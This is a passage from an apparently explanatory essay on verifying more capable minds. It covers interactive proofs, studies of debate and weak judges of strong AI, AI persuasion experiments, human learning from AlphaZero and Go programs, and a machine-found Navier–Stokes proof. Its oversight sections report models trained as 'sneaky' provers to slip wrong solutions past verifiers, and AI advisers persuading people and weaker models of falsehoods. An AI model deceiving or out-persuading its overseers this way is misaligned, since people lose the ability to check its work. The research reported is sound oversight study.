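3. The prover sends 7 + 14y, which is the formula with 7 in place of x. She tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 7 and 21, which do add up to 28.
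4. She picks another random number, say 5, and 7 + 14y gives 77. She then works out g(7, 5) from the original formula. It is also 77, so she accepts the claim.

If the prover claims that the total is 5, it can't send 4x, because 0 and 4 don't add up to 5. The verifier rejects anything except a straight line, because g contains no squares or higher powers, so the prover has to send the formula for a different line, such as 5x. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the false line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 numbers she might pick.

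If she picks 7, the false line gives 35 instead of 28, so the prover has to defend a second false total. It might send 7 + 21y, which passes her check because its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 7 and 28, which add up to 35. But if she then picks 5, this formula gives 112, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. Her own calculation gives 77, so she rejects the claim.

The prover's false claim passes the test only if one of the judge's two random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one. The chance of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the judge runs the whole test three times with new random numbers, the chance of passing all three is less than one in 100,000.

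Her picks have to be unpredictable. If the prover knew she would pick 7, it could send 86 + 35x. This fits the false total of 5, because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 86 and 121, which add up to 207 and leave a remainder of 5. At x = 7 it also gives the true value, 28, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and pass every remaining check.

The protocol saves no work with four numbers. But a similar formula with 100 variables would have about 10³⁰ results to add up, which would take a computer adding a billion a second about 40 trillion years. The verifier would need only 100 rounds and one calculation with the original formula, though she would have to replace 101 with a much larger prime to keep the chance of error small.

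Adi Shamir soon used the same technique to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem stating that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the set that an interactive proof can settle. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows like a fixed power of the question's length instead of doubling with every extra symbol.

One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A computer can find out by trying every possible continuation, remembering only the current one, but on a large board this could take longer than the age of the universe. If a prover knew the answer, a verifier with an ordinary computer could check it in a reasonable time, however much more capable the prover was.

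### Being convinced without learning why

The colour-blind man already knew whether he had swapped the balls when his friend answered, so if she was telling the truth, he could have written down all her answers without her. He learned from them that she could see a difference, but nothing about what it looked like. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier could have produced a realistic record of the whole conversation alone, so he can't learn anything useful from it except that the claim is true. For the same reason, a film of the test wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two friends could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

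If secure encryption is possible, a prover can do the same for any theorem that has a formal proof of manageable length. If Mochizuki had a formal proof of the abc conjecture, he could convince Scholze that it existed without showing him any of it. Scholze would then know that the conjecture was true, but he would have no more idea why than before, and he couldn't use the proof's methods on another problem.

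### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Both kinds of proof need a claim in an exact mathematical form. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get some of the same benefits for solutions in ordinary language. At OpenAI, they first trained a language model on grade-school maths problems by rewarding it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid became slower and less accurate.

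The team then added a smaller model as a verifier and gave the large model two roles. The large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest solutions of both kinds.

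Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. Nobody had trained the model on these people's judgments, so what made a solution clear to a small model apparently made it clearer to people too. People became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

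The model trained for clarity solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The clarity training worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the large model. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the solutions were both weak and hard to follow. The researchers suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings.

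The researchers also used the correct answer to every problem to train both models. Nobody would have those answers for questions that only the more capable mind could solve.

### Judging a debate about a story one hasn't read

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another method in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out.

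Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they haven't read. The debaters had the full text, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. With no help, human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time. They reached 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, and 88% with a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

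The model judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers made the lone adviser more persuasive. A skilled speaker seems to help a judge only if someone equally skilled is arguing back.

These judges knew less than the debaters but weren't necessarily less capable, since any of them could have read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine sets of questions, including some on maths and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed only in being a weaker model. On the maths and logic questions, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and the weakest judge did better alone. Debate still beat a single adviser. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were about equally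 convinced whether its choice was right or wrong.

### What happens as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems succeed at supervising stronger ones. It measures the gap between them in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. It allows for a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger system. Across a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for a game about flaws deliberately hidden in code. Both rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

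A single rating may not show what a judge can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the first copy defend its solution without a critic. The score in the last column combines how well the judge recognised correct solutions with how well it recognised wrong ones.

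| Strong model | Judge | Solved alone by strong model | Solved alone by judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
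| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |

The judge that could solve only one puzzle in eight benefited as much as almost any other. Checking an objection can be much easier than solving the puzzle. A critic might point out that the proposed rule doesn't fit one of the example grids, and the judge can look at that grid. But the two pairs with the widest gaps worked on different problems from the other three, so the table doesn't show that a wide gap is harmless.

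In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked its objections. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checks in at least two-thirds of those reached without a critic, but in less than a third of those reached with one. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of finding out which side was right. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

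They also found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further argument added nothing. That may not be true when researchers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of rebuttal improved training with a deliberately weakened judge, bringing the trained model's accuracy almost up to the level it reached with the stronger judge and a shorter debate.

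Debate has also helped human judges on subjects they know little about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half began with a false belief about their topic. The share who chose the right one of two statements rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, it fell from 51% to 49%, which could be chance.

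Random guessing would get 50%, so 58% is a modest result. The people who read debates also started ten points lower than those with an adviser, which gave them more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. After reading the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

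### Convincing people of things that aren't true

Someone who can't check a claim may go by how convincing it sounds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models judged statements about Covid and climate change after hearing from one adviser. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The smaller of two judge models was swayed as much by a weak adviser as by a strong one, so it couldn't tell which deserved more trust.

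*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar problem with people. When people had little confidence in their initial answers, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to persuade of falsehoods. But confidence protected people little overall, because 45% of the initial answers they held with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

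The largest of these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British political issues, to compare AI with expert human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare beforehand and win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by about 8 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems shifted them by almost 5 points more than the debaters did.

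The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its advantage over the best group of debaters disappeared. Those debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims, but weren't significantly more persuasive. They may have understood the AI's method but been unable to type fast enough to use it.

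Whether the claims were true made little difference to how far people changed their minds. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They could therefore feel informed without understanding the subject any better, like people who wrongly think they know how a helicopter flies.

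The study doesn't show that the AI systems talked people into false conclusions, because a policy opinion isn't simply right or wrong. The findings about accuracy are also correlations, and the participants had no particular reason to check what they read. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that wouldn't help a judge who has to decide by the end of a conversation.

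### What ordinary arguments lack

Interactive proofs protect the verifier from being fooled by a prover of unlimited ability, but only under conditions that ordinary arguments rarely meet. In the sum-check protocol, a false total forces the prover to send a linear function that is wrong at almost every point, so one random test will probably expose it. An ordinary argument can have just one false step, and if that step is one of 1,000, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it.

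A debate is meant to help a weak judge by having the opponent point to the bad step in an argument. That works only if the opponent can find the step, and researchers worry about long, tangled arguments in which neither debater can. Even finding it may not be enough. Scholze and Stix named the exact place where they think Mochizuki's proof fails, and the two sides still disagree about it.

The verifier in the sum-check protocol can check the claim because the last step is a calculation she can do herself, g(7, 5). The marked quotations gave Khan's judges something similar, and so did the example grids in the logic puzzles. A judge of a new economic theory may have nothing she can check so decisively.

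She also can't choose her questions at random, because in a conversation each answer affects what she asks next. This lets a clever speaker lead her away from the weak point. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which tries to apply the mathematical idea to conversations with AI, concludes that any limit on the chance of error must therefore hold after every course the dialogue might take. That condition is hard to meet in a discussion in ordinary language.

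Finally, the theorem assumes a verifier who follows a fixed rule. She accepts if the numbers match, no matter how fluent or confident the prover is. Human judges don't work like that, as Hackenburg's participants showed, and neither do language models.

Mathematicians can avoid some of these problems by writing an argument in Lean, because a program then checks all 1,000 steps instead of a sample of 20. But someone first has to state the claim exactly, which is possible for a theorem about whole numbers and much harder for advice on running an economy.

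## Superhuman chess and Go ideas taught to human players

A grandmaster who wins with a move recommended by a chess program may not know why the move was good. Chess programs have been better than any human since the late 1990s, so chess is a good test of whether people can learn the ideas behind such moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach human players chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Nobody had taught it human strategy, so it might use ideas that no human has had. AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so the researchers had to look for these ideas inside the program.

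### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is likely to win and which moves look promising, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network represents a position as a list of numbers. In the layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most, the list has 16,384 numbers.

They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in this space, which is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the idea.

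Suppose the list had only three numbers, and AlphaZero chose a continuation that leads to (2, 5, 1) over one that leads to (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen continuation a score of 5 and the rejected one a score of 3, so they might represent the reason for the choice. Many other weights would fit a single comparison, so the researchers required the chosen line to score at least as high as several rejected lines at each move, or at least as low if the plan was to prevent something. Of the weights that met this condition, they took the set with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

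The method worked on ideas that already have names. Weights for which pieces were on the board correctly ranked 99% of new examples, and weights for themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles correctly ranked 92%. Shifting the network's internal values in the direction of a theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so the directions seem to affect how it plays.

To find less familiar ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker version of itself. They then tested whether another program could learn each idea, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the idea, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

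The researchers then filtered the ideas for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games through the network. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates after both filters.

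An idea can pass the novelty filter even if humans have already had it. The filter compares the network's representations of human games with its representations of AlphaZero's games, and players may know an idea well but rarely use it.

### Puzzles for four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave agreed to take part as students. Each worked on three or four ideas, starting with four puzzles for each idea. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. Finally, they solved four new puzzles for each idea. The researchers had no explanation of the ideas to offer, so the players had to learn from these examples alone.

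An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages without identifying which player earned each one. The counts below come from multiplying those percentages by the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
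| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle.

### A bishop's detour and a missing pawn

One of the ideas combined improving your own pieces with restricting your opponent's. In one puzzle, White wants to bring a bishop into play and has an obvious square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop further forward, to provoke Black into chasing it away with a one-step pawn push. The bishop then went to the obvious square. Each side had made one extra move, so the only difference was that Black's pawn had advanced.

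That pawn had been sheltering the square where Black's king would go. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, the most powerful piece, for a knight and a bishop, and still comes out ahead because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

The grandmaster who got this puzzle moved the bishop straight to the obvious square, and called the detour "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line. This player solved none of the first four puzzles for this idea but solved two of the four new ones. In one of those two, a bishop move tied a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White turned to the other side of the board. Remembering the earlier detour wouldn't have been enough to find that move.

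Another idea was that extra space can be worth staying a pawn behind. In one of the first puzzles, White is a pawn down but Black's pieces are badly placed. A grandmaster correctly pushed a pawn from beside White's king, but missed a quiet queen move that was part of AlphaZero's plan.

In a later puzzle on the same idea, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because a rook move would let Black keep the extra material. AlphaZero's line allows that reply because the rook ends up on a poor square and White's pawn keeps advancing until it damages Black's pawn structure. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster hadn't learned the idea. The grandmaster's first answer had still counted as correct, so matching AlphaZero's move doesn't prove that a player understands it.

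Schut and colleagues suspect that human rules of thumb make AlphaZero's ideas harder for chess players to grasp. Players learn early to get the king to safety and to count the value of their pieces. AlphaZero was not taught these rules, and it gives up king safety or material more readily than human players do.

### Did the grandmasters learn the ideas?

With only four players, luck is hard to rule out. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve about one time in sixteen. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first.

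A control group would have helped more than a few extra players. Grandmasters who studied a dozen unrelated AlphaZero positions might have improved just as much, by noticing that AlphaZero often plays a quiet move instead of winning back a pawn. The researchers made this comparison with the pupil program, which learned more from examples of the idea than from random positions, but not with the grandmasters.

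The scoring may also have hidden some learning. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. People have good reasons to prefer a safe move to the best one, because they get tired and make mistakes in complicated positions.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the ideas were new to the grandmasters. They may have known an idea and seen that it applied, but missed a crucial move later in their calculations. The bishop's detour supports this, since Schut and colleagues accept that human players already provoke pawn moves in this way. They think the new part may be the queen sacrifice it makes possible. But studying a dozen puzzles is unlikely to have made grandmasters much better at calculating, so if they did improve, they probably learned what to look for.

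*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that would better separate the two explanations. An AI system teaches someone a superhuman chess idea with examples and quizzes, and the person then judges to what extent the idea is present in new positions. Weak calculation would matter less because the person doesn't have to find the best move.

Even if the grandmasters did learn, the filters limit what we can conclude. The grandmasters saw only ideas that another program, an earlier AlphaZero with the same design, could learn from examples. That doesn't mean people could never learn the 97.6% that failed, because many of those were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. But some may have been real ideas that are too hard to teach. Deutsch would predict that people could learn all of them, and this test can't show whether he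 is right because it leaves out the hardest cases.

The 2023 preprint said that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), more cautiously calls the test preliminary and the result a proof of concept. This more cautious description is about right. Some superhuman chess ideas can probably be taught to some of the best players alive.

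### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go comes from far more people. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Similar programs started becoming publicly available in 2017, and professionals have studied with them since.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the best one available. If the best move gives a 60% chance of winning and the player's move gives 57%, the player loses three points and scores 97 out of 100.

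The quality of human Go moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside known sequences was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the others had improved too. By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet players' moves between the 21st and the 50th also got better. Their replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices, which would have made a memorised sequence useless.

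The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to their records, dating them just before AlphaGo's victory so that moves people had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that professionals were only replaying memorised whole-board openings, but they are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale. A player can memorise a sequence for one corner and use it in a game where the other three corners make the whole-board position new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be a copy of its second choice, or of another program's first choice.

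### Copied corners and new ideas

Go players certainly copied a lot in the corners. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in a corner, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most popular after 2017 had hardly ever appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of corner play. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13% for about 15 years before their share rose to 37%.

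The strongest players converged the most. By 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so only a very good player can work out why a pattern is strong and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but the strongest players may also spend more time studying with the programs.

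*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) seems to contradict this picture. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people, going back to 1600, and found that superhuman programs disturbed opening play only modestly and briefly. The main measure, how much the first two moves changed from one year to the next, rose sharply in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level.

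But a lasting change would also produce one sharp rise followed by calm, because each year's games are compared only with the previous year's. Players also have few sensible options for the first two moves, so most of what they learned from the programs would appear later in the game.

Beheim's longer record shows that openings were becoming less varied well before AlphaGo, as a few large groups of players replaced many small ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against crediting or blaming AI alone when players converge. The warning applies less to Choi's corner patterns, which had been stable for years and changed abruptly once the programs came out.

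Players may also have learned something more general. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz in an interview that people expected to copy the programs' new patterns, but the real lesson was that you can break off any pattern if something elsewhere on the board matters more. A player who has learned this can use it in positions no program has shown them.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a change in professional games that fits Morse's description. They measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they added a stone at a random empty point and used KataGo to estimate the effect on each group of stones and each contested area. They repeated this many times to find which parts tend to gain or lose together, then combined the strengths of these links into a single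 number.

Since 2016, professional Go players have left more of the board unsettled and interdependent than they did between 2000 and 2015, and their games have come close to those of Leela Zero, a strong Go program. Simple habits, such as how far players place each stone from the last one, don't seem to explain the change.

Despite the paper's title, AI can't have taught them all of this, because the increase began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. It was steepest after AlphaGo, however. Human players also make more mistakes as unresolved fights pile up, whereas the programs' error rates seem to stay low. People have apparently learned to reach the kind of position that suits the programs, but not to handle it as well as the programs do.

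A 2026 match against KataGo showed how much the best human Go player has improved. Shin Jinseo, ranked first in the world, played three games with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two. In the second game, he got through an extremely complicated corner sequence because he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand.

Morse thinks Shin calculated at least as well as KataGo during the match, and that the program's advantage is its judgement. Shin can see where two plans lead but may not know which resulting position is better, while KataGo's network gives an accurate estimate for each. Players can look up the estimate for any position, but not how the network arrives at it. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Graham quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor, who says top players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general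 principles behind AI moves".

### When the machine is gone

Go players can consult a program again whenever they forget something. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would retain a machine's discovery without further contact with the machine.

The study's 1,155 participants, recruited online, played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of linked positions. Each link adds or subtracts between −50 and +400 points, which earn money, and players see only the links from their current position. Most people avoid losses and look for links worth 200, which earns at most 2,000 points. A better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 early on to reach links worth 400, seven of which bring the total to as much as 2,650.

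The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, copied them, and then tried new networks on their own. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

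One of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that started with machines, people learned it in the next generation. The strategy lasted to the end in 9 of these 15 groups and died out in the other 6. About 90% of the people who could learn directly from a machine chose to, evidently because of its score.

Every network was new, so players couldn't succeed by repeating the moves they had watched. Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to describe their strategy in writing, but didn't show these descriptions to the next generation. In each generation of the groups that had started with machines, between about 30% and 50% of people mentioned taking losses on purpose. These players had learned a rule they could state and apply to new cases, which is more than most of Derex's wheel-builders managed.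 That is still less than knowing why the rule works, and at least half the players didn't mention the rule.

The strategy was also easy to understand once someone had seen it. People missed it because they dislike losses and had only a few minutes to explore, not because they lacked a concept. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a machine's discovery can persist among people than about whether people can understand a difficult discovery.

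Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. It has to be hard for people to find by themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. Their pilot studies showed that the range between too easy and too hard can be narrow. People found the simple strategies without help, but when a strategy needed a long and exact series of moves, they couldn't learn it well enough to pass it on.

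In the team's computer simulation, machines made a lasting difference only if learners copied the best performer from the previous generation. If learners copied someone at random, the discovery usually disappeared. The best performer is easy to identify in Go and the network game because both have scores. In economics or medicine, someone learning from a more capable mind might wait years to find out whether its advice was good.

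A discovery can also be useful without anyone learning it. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, and biologists rely on its predictions. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that, unlike AlphaGo, AlphaFold hasn't yet given its users new intuitions.

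## The AI proof on fluid equations that took experts weeks to read

AlphaFold gives biologists answers without reasons. People should be able to learn more from a mathematical proof, even one written by a machine, because it consists of reasons. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof by AI agents about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found it.

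### Can a smooth flow reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration to fluids such as water and air. Forecasters use the equations to predict the weather, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey pour slowly, works against blowup by evening out differences in speed. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

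In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Proving any one of four statements would solve it. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. Statements C and D are that a fluid can blow up, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on it.

OpenAI says its proof establishes C and D. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force stirs it, and its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. A or B could still be true, because they are about fluids with no external force.

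When a force is allowed, the hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth throughout. You can write down any flow, put it into the equations and work out what force would produce it. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too, and an infinite force producing an infinite speed is unsurprising.

### A shrinking vortex and its ripples

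Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the argument for human readers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they build a vortex whose core gets narrower and faster. If the core has width λ, then, ignoring a small correction, the time left before the blowup is proportional to λ², the speed to 1/λ and the core's volume to λ³.

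Each time the core halves in width, its speed doubles and its volume falls to an eighth. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy falls by half. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

OpenAI compares the stretched vortex to spaghetti. The small correction makes the core's length shrink slightly more slowly than its width, in proportion to λ^(1−δ), where δ is less than 1/200. The core would have to become more than 10⁶⁰ times narrower before its length doubled relative to its width, so this stretching will not be observed in a river.

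The vortex alone doesn't obey the equations. In a ring-shaped region around the core, some momentum is missing, and the missing amount grows without limit as the core shrinks. Supplying it from outside would take an infinite force. Instead, pulses, which are small, rapid ripples in the flow, supply it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how the pulses work.

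Ripples can carry momentum even if their velocities average out to zero. Suppose some fluid moves outward at a speed of 2 while circling 3 faster than average, and then moves inward at 2 while circling 3 slower than average. The outward flow of circling momentum is 2 × 3 = 6 in the first case and (−2) × (−3) = 6 in the second, so the ripple carries momentum outward the whole time.

Only certain ripples are possible in this vortex. Fluid near the centre turns faster than fluid further out, and this difference strengthens a ripple before viscosity damps it. Lei and Ren use two families of ripples at each place, each carrying momentum in its own direction. The momentum a ripple carries is proportional to the square of its strength, so changing the strength can't reverse the momentum's direction. If one family pushes north-east and the other north-west, together they can push north but never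 south. The missing momentum must therefore always lie between the two directions, and much of the proof goes into designing a vortex for which it does.

The ripples leave small errors, and correcting some of these takes a push in a direction outside that range. A small change in a ripple's strength can supply this push. Suppose a ripple of strength 10 carries 100 units of momentum. Weakening it by 0.1 changes the momentum to 9.9² = 100 − 2 + 0.01. The −2 is the push, and the 0.01 is a much smaller error. The proof repeats such corrections until the remaining error fades faster than any power of λ as the core shrinks. An outside force can then make up the rest and stay smooth. The ripples never leave the ring, so they can't undo the growth in speed outside it.

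### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, all running on an unreleased model. It also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, without using an outside force on the fluid.

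The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours turning the result into a formal proof in Lean.

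The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, while working on the problem. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 740 years to read them all.

Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. On 10 September, according to TechCentral.ie, it said an investigation had found no possible influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

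### What a Lean check certifies

Most mathematicians accepted the result before anyone had explained the proof to them, because they trusted the Lean version. Every step in Lean has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, whereas in a paper an author can write "clearly" and skip the reasoning. A Lean proof that the square of an even number is even, for example, has to show that if n = 2k, then n² = 2 × 2k². Software can fill in many of these routine steps.

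A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that automates such work and relies on the kernel to guarantee that its proofs are correct. However complicated or unreliable the software that finds a proof is, the kernel will reject any proof that contains a mistake. Asterisk's *Automating Math* likens the check to clicking a "verify" button.

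People still have to check that the Lean theorem means what they think it means. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 is 0, so a statement about differences can look right and mean something else. They also have to check that the proof has no extra assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", which lets Lean accept an unfinished step. The code from Mochizuki's group had gaps of this general kind.

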